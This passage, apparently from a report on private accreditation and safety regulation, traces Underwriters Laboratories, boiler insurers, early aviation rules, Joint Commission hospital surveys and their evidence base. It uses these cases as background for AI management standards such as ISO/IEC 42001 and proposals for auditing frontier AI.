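# Private accreditation before binding law: its safety record and the case of ISO/IEC 42001

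## What private accreditors do and how their rules become binding

Private accreditation is safety regulation run by non-governmental bodies, which write safety requirements, check that others meet them, or both. Underwriters Laboratories has tested electrical goods in the United States since the 1890s, the Joint Commission surveys American hospitals, and a large international industry audits companies against standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Legislators have often stepped in later, adopting the private rules or leaving the checking to the private bodies. The same process has now begun with AI. In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, and companies can be certified against it.

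A standard is a published set of requirements, voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. It uses "accreditation" to mean formal recognition that a certification body works to international standards. Hospitals use the word differently, to mean that a private body has inspected and approved the hospital. Here, "private accreditor" covers all these organisations, whichever part of the work they do.

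### The certification chain

An ordinary management certificate involves four parties: the organisation that wrote the standard, an accreditation body, a certification body, and the client that wants the certificate.

The standard writer publishes the requirements and usually takes no further part. ISO issues no certificates and does not allow its logo on them, so no company is "certified by ISO". Standard writers commonly earn their money from the text, so anyone who wants to follow such a standard or audit against it normally pays for a copy. ASTM, an American non-profit that writes technical standards for many industries, funds this work by selling and licensing the standards, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026).

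The certification body sends the auditors and decides whether to grant the certificate. It signs a legally enforceable contract with the client, and the client pays it. Clause 4.2.2 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, identifies that payment as a potential threat to impartiality. ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditation body, repeats this point in its guidance on conflicts of interest.

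The accreditation body in turn audits the certification body and charges it a fee. These audits usually take place once a year, and a certification body that fails them can lose its accreditation, as the certification company DNV explains in *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification*. Most countries have a national accreditation body. A global association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, sits above these national bodies. It replaced two older associations on 1 January 2026, as IAF, one of the two, announced in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). None of this supervision is compulsory, so an unsupervised firm may also sell certificates. ISO advises buyers to check for accreditation but adds that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable.

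At both levels, the organization being examined pays its examiner. The people who rely on the result, such as customers, patients or those who live beside the factory, usually have no contract with anyone in the chain.

The rules are meant to limit this conflict without removing the payment. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* illustrates this. Assessors at NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, use the form to vet firms that want to certify AI management systems. The firm must review its finances and sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its judgement. It may not offer consultancy on management systems, and if it has carried out a client's internal audits, it should wait at least two years before certifying that client. Under an additional rule for AI, the firm may not advise its ISO/IEC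 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The firm must also hold insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

It is less certain how strict these controls are in practice. ACCREDIA's guidance allows a certification body to depend financially on one dominant client, provided that the body manages the risk and ACCREDIA's assessors monitor it more closely. According to the same guidance, assessors can hardly ever trace some kinds of side income from the accounts that certification bodies show them. This is a real weakness, but a conflict of interest does not by itself prove that audits are lenient. Proving that would require comparing audit results with what actually happened at the audited firms.

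### What the inspector examines

Inspectors may examine a product, a site or a management system, and this choice greatly affects what they can notice.

*Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010), from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, describes how a private laboratory certifies a product such as an extension cord. The laboratory tests a sample against a published product standard. If the sample passes, the laboratory inspects the factory to verify that production units will match the sample, then issues its certification and lets the manufacturer put the laboratory's mark on every unit. Inspectors return periodically to check that the factory still makes the same cord. The approval covers only the cord as the laboratory evaluated it, so anyone who later modifies the cord voids the approval, even though the mark stays on.

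Hospitals are the usual example of sites that inspectors examine as a whole. Inspectors walk the wards, look at fire exits and drug cupboards, watch staff at work and read patient files. They see many hazards and how these affect one another, but only during the visit and in the places they enter.

A management system is more abstract. It consists of the policies, roles, procedures and reviews by which an organisation controls some activity. Suppose a bakery holds a certificate to ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. The auditor picks a few entries from the complaints log and checks whether the bakery handled them as its own procedure requires. The auditor also interviews the shift manager and looks at training records, but does not need to test the bread. The certificate attests to orderly management. An orderly bakery probably does make fewer bad loaves, but that is an assumption.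 The auditor also works from samples, and ACCREDIA lists sampling among the risks that a certification body has to weigh.

The industry treats these activities as distinct. *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a set of training slides from the American accreditation body PJLA, lists a separate international standard for each: ISO/IEC 17025 for testing, 17020 for inspection, 17065 for product certification and 17021-1 for management systems. The public sees a logo or a certificate in every case and has little reason to know which activity it represents.

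### How a private rule gains force

Private rules begin as advice, and insurance is one way they become binding in practice. An insurer may refuse cover, or charge more for it, unless the owner of a building or machine follows the rule. Nobody has to buy the policy, but a business that cannot borrow or trade without one has little choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the same pressure to developers of the most capable AI systems. It recommends that governments settle insurers' open questions about excluding AI risks from policies, and that public buyers insist on explicit cover for those risks.

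Purchasing conditions work similarly. A large customer requires the certificate in its contracts, and suppliers must obtain it or lose the business. This affects only firms that want the contract. ISO notes that certification is a contractual or legal requirement in some industries. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest terms for health and defence.

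A standard cited in a code or statute applies to everyone the law covers. UL Standards & Engagement, which writes standards within the Underwriters Laboratories group, describes its standards as voluntary for manufacturers until a building, energy, electrical or fire code refers to them, at which point they become legally required. A standard may pass through more than one private body before it becomes law. ASTM wrote ten of the standards cited in the 2018 International Building Code. The International Code Council, another private body, wrote the code itself, and Philadelphia, among other places, adopted it as law. Legislatures that cite a standard typically name it without reproducing its content.

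This creates two difficulties, both of which came up in the litigation over those ten standards. First, people may have to pay to read rules that bind them. UpCodes, a company that runs a searchable library of building codes, had put the standards online free of charge, and ASTM sued. In 2026 a federal appeals court refused to order their removal while the case continued, because it thought UpCodes' fair-use defence was likely to succeed. Second, although citation can turn a private rule into law quickly, the law can become outdated when the private body revises its text. ASTM has since updated nine of the ten standards, but a law that names the 2018 code still refers to the old versions.

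American workplace law also leaves the checking of some safety products to private laboratories. According to OSHA's list of these requirements, every fire door on an exit route, including its frame and hardware, must be listed or approved by a recognised laboratory, and employers may use only approved portable fire extinguishers. Private standards organisations, rather than OSHA's rules, specify what makes these products safe. OSHA evaluates the laboratories and decides what each may certify.

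Legislators can give private work official effect in two other ways. Under deemed status, a privately accredited hospital counts as meeting the conditions of Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Under the European Union's presumption of conformity, the law presumes that a company following an officially cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

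### Reasonable care and The T.J. Hooper

A private rule can also gain force in court without any legislation. In a negligence case, the question is whether the defendant took reasonable care, and what others in the trade do is evidence on that question. The leading American decision on how much weight such evidence carries concerns two tugboats.

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for the north, each towing three coal barges. Off New Jersey they met an easterly gale, and the last barge in each tow sank. Four other tugs on the same route had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater the day before, and three of their masters testified that they had received weather reports by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their masters' private radio sets, which did not work properly.

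No statute required the tugs in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp* to carry a radio. The trial judge, Coxe, noted that the radio law applied only to steamers that carried, or were licensed to carry, fifty or more people. He based the duty to carry a radio on custom instead. One tug captain had said that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs had radios, and Coxe concluded that carrying one was almost a universal practice.

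The appeals court upheld the result in July 1932 on a different ground. Judge Learned Hand found no such custom (*The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*, reproduced on the case-law site Go Syfert). He wrote that only one company fitted its tugs with radios, and the others left the matter to their crews. Hand also held that custom was not the measure of care. If it had been, the owner of the tugs might well have escaped liability. He reasoned that ordinary practice is usually prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and "Courts must in the end say what is required." A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave crews warning of dangers they could learn about in no other way.

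Hand did not strictly need to go so far, because some in the trade had radios and some had none, and he said himself that in such a case the court need not pause. Later courts took up his broader statement. *Leibfried v. Caterpillar*, a 2023 federal district court decision that Go Syfert lists, quotes a 2013 appeals ruling for the point that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive as to negligence liability". A company that follows its industry's standard therefore has useful evidence of care but could still lose. Hand's decision also exposes companies that wait for the rest of their trade, because once some firms have adopted a workable precaution, a claimant can point to them and ask why the defendant did not do the same.

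Hand's treatment of the radio statute is less convincing. He set it aside as a rule about transmitters for calling for help, but the 1912 text, as the Department of Commerce printed it, required apparatus that could both transmit and receive. Coxe's reason, that the law did not cover tugs with small crews, was better. Congress had required working radios on larger steamers about sixteen years before the barges sank, and coal tows stayed outside the rule until a court dealt with them.

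### Frontier AI and frontier risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. Brundage and colleagues include systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the set of frontier systems keeps changing. Frontier risk is the severe harm that such systems might cause or make possible: help with a biological or cyber attack, loss of human control over the system, or theft of the model itself. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover a wider range of risks, including ordinary errors and addiction to AI. They point out that a model can cause harm even if a company uses it only internally, and an inspector who looks only at products on sale would miss that harm.

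### A test of anticipation and lag

Three dates make it possible to compare fields as different as electrical wiring and AI: those of the first known harm of a given kind, the private rule against it, and the binding law. If the private rule came before the harm, the accreditor anticipated it. If the rule came after, the gap shows how late the accreditor was. The time between the rule and the law shows how long compliance stayed optional. It also matters whether the inspection covered the thing that caused the harm.

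The tugboat case shows roughly how a practice can become binding, though it involved trade practice and no private accreditor. Some masters and one company had radios before the barges sank in 1928, so part of the trade had anticipated the danger. The binding duty for tugs came from the courts, on appeal, more than four years later. Someone had examined the barges' pumps, but they failed in the storm. Judge Hand called the examinations perfunctory and thought adequate ones would have prevented the loss. Inspection can therefore fail through carelessness as well as by examining the wrong thing.

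The dates need cautious reading. A rule that works leaves few accidents to record, so the historical record probably makes private bodies look slower to act than they were. The dates can also make them look faster, because a rule may be published years before many firms follow it. Frontier AI poses a more basic problem. Some of the gravest risks, such as large-scale loss of human control, have not yet caused a first harm against which to compare a rule's date, so any assessment must rest mostly on what the inspectors actually examine.

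## Insurers, engineers and the first safety marks, 1894 to 1926

American fire insurers were among the first private bodies to set safety rules for electricity, because they paid when buildings burned. The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed more than 17,000 buildings, and other cities suffered fires on a similar scale. Lytton (2014), in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, draws on the historian Scott Knowles to explain why city governments did little about these fires. Public interest faded soon after each fire, and developers and ordinary citizens resisted anything that raised building costs. Officials also lacked the staff and knowledge to inspect a fast-growing city.

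The insurers were better organised. Seventy-five companies had formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1866, according to *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025). The industry's underwriting business still made a net loss of nearly $80 million between 1860 and 1907, and state regulators had begun to scrutinise premiums, so insurers had good reason to reduce the number of fires. In 1892 the National Board brought together the inspectors who checked electric lighting for insurers, and in 1897 it published an electrical code. Such a code sets out how to install a switch, but someone also has to check whether the switch itself is safe.

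### From the Chicago fair to a laboratory

The World's Columbian Exposition of 1893 in Chicago had miles of electrical wiring close to buildings faced with plaster and jute, and its insurers considered refusing cover. They called in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected installations for fire insurers in Boston. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, reports that Merrill had already urged his Boston employer to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the employer had turned him down. At the fair he followed the fire patrols and reviewed the wiring and alarms, and the insurers went ahead with the policies partly because of his inspections.

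UL's own accounts differ slightly on how well this worked. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says the fair had no major electrical fire, while the authorised history says small ones persisted.

Two regional insurers' organisations then paid for Merrill to open a laboratory above a Chicago fire patrol station, with $350 of equipment. He signed its first test report on 24 March 1894, on an asbestos paper whose maker claimed it neither burned nor absorbed water. Merrill found that the paper did not burn but did absorb water, so it was no use as electrical insulation.

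The finding was correct about fire and electrical faults, which were what Merrill was testing for. Fire insurers did not pay for lung disease, and asbestos dust later proved deadly to people who inhaled it. The authorised history acknowledges that UL and other fire experts had helped to make asbestos popular in homes and schools, but argues that the material also saved many lives.

In 1895 Merrill's small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The laboratory published its first list of approved fittings and devices in 1897 according to Lytton, or in 1898 according to Wernick's company history, *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. Merrill incorporated the laboratory as Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901, under a charter that allowed it to contract with manufacturers about recommending their goods to insurers. UL had been testing for nine years when it published its first safety standard,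 for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903 (Brady, *129 Years*).

That same year a fire in Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, which its owners had advertised as fireproof, killed 602 people. The theatre's extinguishers were little more than tubes of baking soda. UL, a private body based in the same city, issued its first label for a fire extinguisher in 1905, after these deaths.

### The label and the factory visits

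Merrill also began regular inspections at the extinguisher manufacturer's plant. In a 1914 speech, reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (2012), he dated the label service to 1905, though the authorised history gives 1906. He argued in the speech that a test on one sample told buyers little about the goods that later left the factory.

To get a UL label, a manufacturer applied with a description of the device, and UL replied with the number and sizes of samples it wanted. Engineers tested the samples, which took about a month on average in 1916. A council of outside experts, which had 22 members in 1914, had to approve the engineers' report. Inspectors then visited the factory, daily if necessary, and compared the output with the approved sample. Only goods that matched received a label.

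For some industries, UL also obtained labelled goods that had been in use for months or years, tested them again, and drew up monthly estimates of their faults. Retesting is a more demanding check than a factory visit because it can show that the original test missed something. By 1914 UL had inspectors at about 1,000 factories, and 60 per cent of its work took place outside its own plant.

UL charged the same testing fee whether a product passed or failed, and about half failed. The flat fee removed the most obvious reason to be lenient, although a manufacturer that kept failing could still take its business elsewhere. Council members were not allowed to have a commercial interest in the devices they reviewed, but many were insurance men, so the council represented insurers better than it represented building occupants.

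### How the insurers' incentive worked

A fire insurer covers thousands of buildings, so if a common type of socket is faulty, the insurer pays for the resulting fires, while the manufacturer may lose very little. Property owners also want safer sockets but cannot easily test them. It therefore made sense for insurers to pay for testing jointly, since they would all benefit from the results. The National Board could organise this because its members already collected over 90 per cent of American insurance premiums in 1875.

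Insurers then made cover conditional on UL-approved building materials, as Lytton reports, and owners who used labelled goods could expect lower premiums. Manufacturers who wanted to sell to those owners needed the label and paid UL for it. UL issued about 40 million labels in 1913 and, according to Crawford and Goh, some 50 million a month by 1923.

These fees allowed UL to stop relying on the insurers' money in 1916 or 1917. Its income then came from the companies whose goods it judged, a conflict of interest found in most certification today. The authorised history quotes letters in which Merrill feared that an antitrust case would damage UL's reputation, and he asked to change the letterhead from "under the direction of" the National Board to "established by" it. A body that can keep a product off the market can also abuse that power. *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990), an independent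 study of public and private rule-making, describes how the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) later lost an antitrust case over a "blatantly anticompetitive" reading of its boiler code.

In principle, insurers could also learn from their claims which tests to change, and there is some evidence that this happened. Insurance representatives sat on UL's councils, and UL's newsletter printed accounts of electrical fires and accidents for its testing engineers. UL also investigated complaints. When a labelled fire hose burst in one town, a UL agent had the fire chief repeat the test and saw the hose begin to smoke where it rubbed against a timber fence. UL concluded that the town had misused the hose. That may well be right, but UL was judging a complaint about its own label and is also the source of the story. The link from claims to tests is less well documented than the funding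 or the pressure on manufacturers.

The pressure also failed to keep some dangerous products off the market. Electric irons became popular after 1912, although early models often started fires. UL refused to approve any for fourteen years, but people kept buying them. It listed its first iron in 1926, when a model with automatic temperature control passed, as Wernick recounts.

Private safety standards gained legal force piecemeal. Many municipalities adopted all or part of the model building code that the National Board issued in 1905, and local governments wrote UL standards into their own codes. Yet in 1928 a UL official still told an audience that UL's findings had no legal authority behind them.

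It is hard to say how many fires this prevented. Crawford and Goh point out that American home fires fell by 54 per cent between 1980 and 2023 and give early insurers and UL much of the credit, but too much else changed over the intervening century for the figure to prove it. Knowles's history also concludes that UL reduced the risk from building materials and consumer products when government lacked the expertise and the will. Lytton relies on that judgement but concedes that it is very general. Cheit examined particular standards, though from the 1970s and 1980s, and found that private bodies often relied on educated guesses, that most of the results were reasonable, and that the unreasonable ones were more often too strict than too lax. UL's later failures complicate this mostly favourable assessment.

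### Boilers: a state acts before the national code

Insurers had been inspecting steam boilers for a generation before UL existed. The practice began in Manchester, England, where an association of steam users inspected its members' boilers but paid nothing if one exploded. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an early actuarial paper, suggests that this omission may have prompted the founding in 1859 of the first company to combine inspection with insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866. Its founders reasoned that insurance would give owners an incentive to have boilers inspected and guarantee the quality of the inspection, according to the company's own account, *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*.

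In January 1871, Hartford Steam Boiler's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and recorded 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to figures reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). They looked inside only 363 of the boilers. Two years earlier, the company had 2,500 boilers under its care and reported slight damage to one of them in a month, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. This is a good record, but an insurer that can turn away bad boilers will have fewer explosions for that reason alone. HSB's *The Company* claims that the firm's "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for boiler design, manufacture and maintenance.

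Engineers moved more slowly. ASME, founded in 1880, was considering uniform methods of testing boilers by 1885, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. ASME did not publish a national boiler code until almost thirty years later.

In the meantime, a boiler exploded at the R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on 20 March 1905. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which is separate from the fire insurers' board, described the disaster in its bulletin a century later. The factory kept a boiler from 1890 in reserve beside newer ones, though the chief engineer distrusted it and was reluctant to use it. That cold morning he connected it to provide more steam, and shortly before eight o'clock it blew apart and tore through the four-storey wooden building. Broken gas lines fed the fire that followed. Fifty-eight people died and about 150 were injured.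 *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in the Hartford company's journal, *The Locomotive*, described the whole country as profoundly shocked.

Massachusetts established its Board of Boiler Rules in about 1907, after two years of legislative work. The inspectors' bulletin credits state lawmakers, boiler inspectors and manufacturers, while ASME's account credits ASME with assembling the five-member board six months after an incident in 1906. Private engineers may well have helped draft the rules, but the state made them compulsory. Among other things, the rules limited cast-iron boilers to a pressure of 25 pounds per square inch.

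ASME published the first edition of its Boiler Code in 1914, though the inspectors' bulletin dates the first nationwide rules to 1915. The bulletin credits the Massachusetts board with prompting the national code, which was meant to make manufacturing standards uniform from state to state. In this case the law prompted the private standard, and other legislatures then adopted the private text. Cheit found it written into law throughout the United States and Canada.

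South Carolina was the last state to pass a boiler safety law, in 2005. Its legislators had introduced twenty bills over thirty years, and commercial users of boilers and pressure vessels had opposed them. Supporters had few accident figures to show, because without a law nobody had to report accidents. The bill that succeeded left out pressure vessels. It was already before the state's lower house when a boiler explosion killed an operator, Tommy Jarvis, and his family then campaigned for it. Under the act, the ASME code counts as good engineering practice, and an insurance certificate counts as evidence of inspection if it shows that someone inspected and approved the boiler, so insurers still do part of the checking.

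### Aircraft: a private system too small to last

After its success with electrical goods, UL tried to do the same in aviation. According to IRMI's *Flying Machines and Early Airline Insurance*, a broken propeller caused the first fatal aeroplane accident in 1908, and underwriters at Lloyd's wrote the first aviation policy in 1912. After the First World War, civil flying grew in the United States without a federal agency to regulate it. Insurers had to rely on pilots to report their own experience, and many pilots exaggerated their hours or left out accidents.

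The National Aircraft Underwriters Association turned to UL in 1920. From July 1921 its members would insure an aircraft against fire, theft or collision only if UL had registered it. In August UL published *Rules of the Air*, which UL Research Institutes' *Safety Takes Flight* calls the first US rules for civilian aircraft. To register, pilots had to supply a full flying history, a medical examination and two references, and UL suspended the registration after any crash.

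Registration mostly recorded an aircraft's owner, pilot, maker and specifications. UL therefore added an airworthiness certificate, valid for a year. An engineer inspected the aircraft and filled in a 17-page report, then watched from the ground while the pilot flew it and noted speed, oil pressure and water temperature.

Few people took part. About 1,200 civil pilots were flying in the United States in 1921, but by 1925 UL had registered only 47 pilots and 44 planes. Only 11 planes received airworthiness certificates, although UL had recruited 33 inspectors around the country. Wernick puts the number of certificates at 35, probably through confusion with the number of planes registered, which the authorised history gives as 35. According to UL Research Institutes, it was becoming clear by 1923 that aviation needed airports, airways and enforceable traffic laws, which only government could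 provide. This is a more convincing account of the move to federal law than the authorised history's claim that UL's success set the stage for it, because participation was too low to call the scheme a success.

President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, the year after UL closed its aviation department. According to the FAA's *William P MacCracken Jr*, the act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and their major components, and investigating accidents. The government also took on the airways and navigation aids.

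### When private bodies could act early

| Hazard | Early known harm | Private rule or check | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods | Fires at the Chicago fair in 1893, and probably earlier | UL tests from 1894, label from about 1905 | City codes, at various dates |
| Boilers | Explosions before 1866, including the steamship *Sultana* in 1865 | Insurers' inspections from 1866, ASME code in 1914 | Massachusetts in about 1907, South Carolina in 2005 |
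| Aircraft | First death in 1908 | UL registration and rules in 1921 | Air Commerce Act in 1926 |

None of these private bodies acted before the first harm. UL came closest with electrical goods, because it was testing sockets and wires before most households had electricity. In aviation it acted thirteen years after the first death but five years before federal law. Boiler insurers began inspecting about four decades before Massachusetts acted, but they reached only the owners who bought their policies. Cheit finds that private bodies generally tend to step in early and keep revising their standards, while governments tend to act late, often after a disaster, and then leave their rules alone. UL's electrical work fits this pattern well. Massachusetts fits it only in part, because it waited for a disaster but still acted before ASME had a national code.

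Early action seems to have depended most on someone having to pay for the harm soon after it happened, as fire and boiler insurers did. Nobody funding UL in 1894 stood to pay for asbestos disease decades later. It also helped that engineers could reproduce the hazard without waiting for an accident, by overheating a wire or putting a boiler under pressure.

Insurers also needed enough customers to have influence. Fire insurers covered so much property that manufacturers could hardly ignore them, but a pilot who flew uninsured could ignore UL and still share the sky with pilots who had registered. New products were also easier to control than old equipment. UL could withhold its label from a new socket before anyone bought it, but labeling new goods did nothing about a fifteen-year-old boiler that a factory wanted to keep using.

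## Hospital accreditation from the 1918 survey to Medicare and today

Surgeons, rather than insurers, wrote the first private safety rules for American hospitals, partly to prevent needless surgery. Their professional body, the American College of Surgeons, describes in its history of the campaign a case that a reformer named Climenko considered typical. A doctor assured a generally healthy man with stomach trouble that an exploratory operation was safe and that he would be back at work within ten days. The man haemorrhaged and died on the operating table.

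The College responded with the Minimum Standard, a single page that required hospitals to have an organised medical staff, accurate records and adequate facilities. When its inspectors first surveyed hospitals in 1918, only 89 of the 692 with at least 100 beds met the standard. A speaker at the American College of Surgeons later called this "astounding", given how little the standard required. The standard was therefore well ahead of ordinary practice, although it came long after the harm. It did not cover whether patients recovered, so a hospital could in theory keep excellent records of poor surgery, but without records it was hard to tell good surgery from bad.

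The single page grew into an 18-page manual, then to 152 pages by 1970 and 750 by 2012, according to a timeline from the American College of Surgeons. In 1951 the College joined the main associations of doctors and hospitals in founding the Joint Commission, which took over the programme. The people who ran hospitals therefore had a say, through their associations, in how inspectors would judge them. The Commission now accredits or certifies more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025).

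### Deemed status and a protected accreditor

When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it needed a way to decide which hospitals were fit to receive federal money, so it gave deemed status to hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited. The private programme had been running for almost half a century by then. Hospitals could choose inspection by a state agency instead, and those that do so today are mostly small and rural.

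The law also limited the government's power over the Joint Commission. Other accreditors needed approval from the agency now called the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which could put them on probation if they performed badly. CMS had no such power over the Joint Commission's hospital programme and could not restrict or remove its authority, according to *Medicare* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. CMS could only send state inspectors to check a sample of accredited hospitals, and it had cut that sample from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

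The report's sponsors, Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Pete Stark, released it with a bill to change this (*News Conference with Rep. Pete Stark of California*, 2004). The Joint Commission told GAO that it did not object to CMS having the same authority over it as over its competitors. Congress ended the Joint Commission's special position after more than forty years, in the Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act of 2008. The Joint Commission must now apply to CMS for approval, which lasts at most six years.

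### What surveyors do in a hospital

The Joint Commission inspects hospitals unannounced every 18 to 36 months, in visits it calls surveys, while the competing accreditor DNV visits every year, according to *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018). In 2004 the Joint Commission still told hospitals when it was coming, and GAO reported that it planned to stop giving notice in 2006.

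Much of a survey consists of "tracers", which the Joint Commission made central to its process in 2004. A surveyor might choose a patient with a broken hip, read the record, and then follow the patient's route through the emergency department, operating theatre and ward. At each stop the surveyor asks staff how they identified the patient, checked the drugs and handed over to the next team. This reveals gaps between departments better than inspecting each one separately, but a surveyor can follow only a few patients in a visit.

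Surveyors also check whether staff follow the hospital's own rules. The Joint Commission leaves hospitals to write many of their own policies and then holds them to those policies, as AMA's *Are organizations only held accountable to Joint Commission standards?* explains. If one hospital promises hourly checks on certain patients and another promises checks every two hours, a two-hour gap could count against only the first. This part of a hospital survey resembles a management-system audit. Lam and colleagues likewise observe that surveys still focus more on structures and processes than on patient outcomes.

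After the visit, the hospital must correct what the surveyors found. The most important findings for Medicare are "condition-level" deficiencies, which endanger patients or substantially limit a hospital's ability to give adequate care. According to CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), such a deficiency can lead to expulsion from Medicare. Hospitals seem to lose accreditation rarely. One concern listed in a CMS fact sheet (2026) is that some facilities kept their accreditation even after Medicare had expelled them over quality and safety.

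### What state inspectors found afterwards

GAO's 2004 report is the best-known test of what the Joint Commission's surveys missed. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, state inspectors checked 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and found serious deficiencies in 157. The Joint Commission had reported no comparable problem in 123 of those 157 hospitals, or 78 per cent. It had missed about 69 per cent of the individual deficiencies. About half of those it missed concerned the hospital's physical environment, including fire safety, according to AAPC, an association for medical coders. Fire was a well-known risk, and private inspectors had been looking for fire hazards since the nineteenth century.

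Because a hospital can deteriorate between inspections, CMS staff considered whether each problem had probably existed when the Joint Commission visited, and the Joint Commission could dispute their conclusions. The Joint Commission still objected that GAO had ignored deficiencies that accreditation surveyors had found and hospitals had fixed before state inspectors arrived. GAO confirmed that it had counted only what the Joint Commission missed, and it did not generalise from the sample to all accredited hospitals. The deficiencies amounted to only 2 per cent of the roughly 11,000 Medicare conditions that state inspectors checked.

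Some of the disagreement in the later sample may also reflect mistakes by state inspectors, whose work GAO had called unreliable in 1979 compared with the Joint Commission's. But 123 hospitals is too many for such mistakes to explain, and one serious failure in nursing or fire safety can endanger many patients. The study is good evidence that accredited hospitals had dangerous problems their accreditor did not report, but weaker evidence of how common this was nationally.

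CMS has since published a similar measure, the disparity rate, which is the share of all checked surveys in which the accreditor missed at least one condition-level deficiency that the state found. For hospitals it was 42 per cent in the 2019 fiscal year, down five percentage points from the year before. The same calculation for GAO's sample gives about 25 per cent (123 out of 500). Comparing the two rates gives no sign of improvement, but it does not prove that surveys became worse, because the newer rate covers all hospital accreditors and CMS changed how many hospitals it checked.

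GAO had already warned that this measure can hide poor inspection. Suppose an accreditor misses 80 per cent of the hospitals with serious deficiencies. If 60 hospitals in a sample of 200 have such deficiencies, it misses 48, and the disparity rate is 24 per cent. If only 20 have them, it misses 16, and the rate falls to 8 per cent, even though the accreditor is no better at finding them.

### Fewer deaths while the surveyors are there

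Missed deficiencies matter less if surveys make patients safer in other ways. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) tested this by comparing patients admitted during a Joint Commission survey with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. The study used Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals for 2008 to 2012, covering about 245,000 admissions in survey weeks and 1.46 million in the surrounding weeks. Because the visits were unannounced, survey weeks should otherwise have resembled the surrounding weeks, and the patients in the two groups were similar.

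Of the patients admitted during survey weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in other weeks. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or roughly one fewer death per 800 admissions. To check whether chance could explain the drop, the researchers shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5 per cent of the resulting changes. The drop was larger in major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent.

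This is the most convincing evidence that surveys affect patients, because it compares each hospital with itself a few weeks apart. It is also a problem for accreditation, which lasts up to three years, because Barnett and colleagues found lower mortality only during the week of the visit. They found no significant change in *C. difficile* infections, deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital, or two standard measures of safety incidents, so it is hard to say what staff did differently or whether they could keep it up all year.

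### Accredited and state-surveyed hospitals compared

Lam and colleagues asked whether accredited hospitals have better results in general. They studied 4.2 million Medicare admissions at 4,400 hospitals in 2014. Private bodies had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, and state agencies had surveyed the other 1,063. The admissions were for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. The team adjusted for factors including age, other illnesses, hospital size and teaching status, and compared hospitals within the same region.

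| Result | Accredited | State-surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, and patients rated the state-surveyed hospitals higher. The difference in medical deaths had a P value of 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.0125 that Lam and colleagues had set because they were testing several outcomes.

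The main objection is that the state-surveyed hospitals were mostly very small. Of the 1,063 hospitals, 987 had fewer than 100 beds, only four had 400 or more, and none was a major teaching hospital. The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini argued in the College's bulletin that large hospitals treat the sickest patients and that billing data do not record how severe an illness is (Pellegrini 2019, *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*). Two Joint Commission executives, David Baker and Mark Chassin, made the same case in a formal reply. They added that hip replacements made up more than 80 per cent of the operations at state-surveyed hospitals (Porter, *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?*), so the surgical comparison covers little else.

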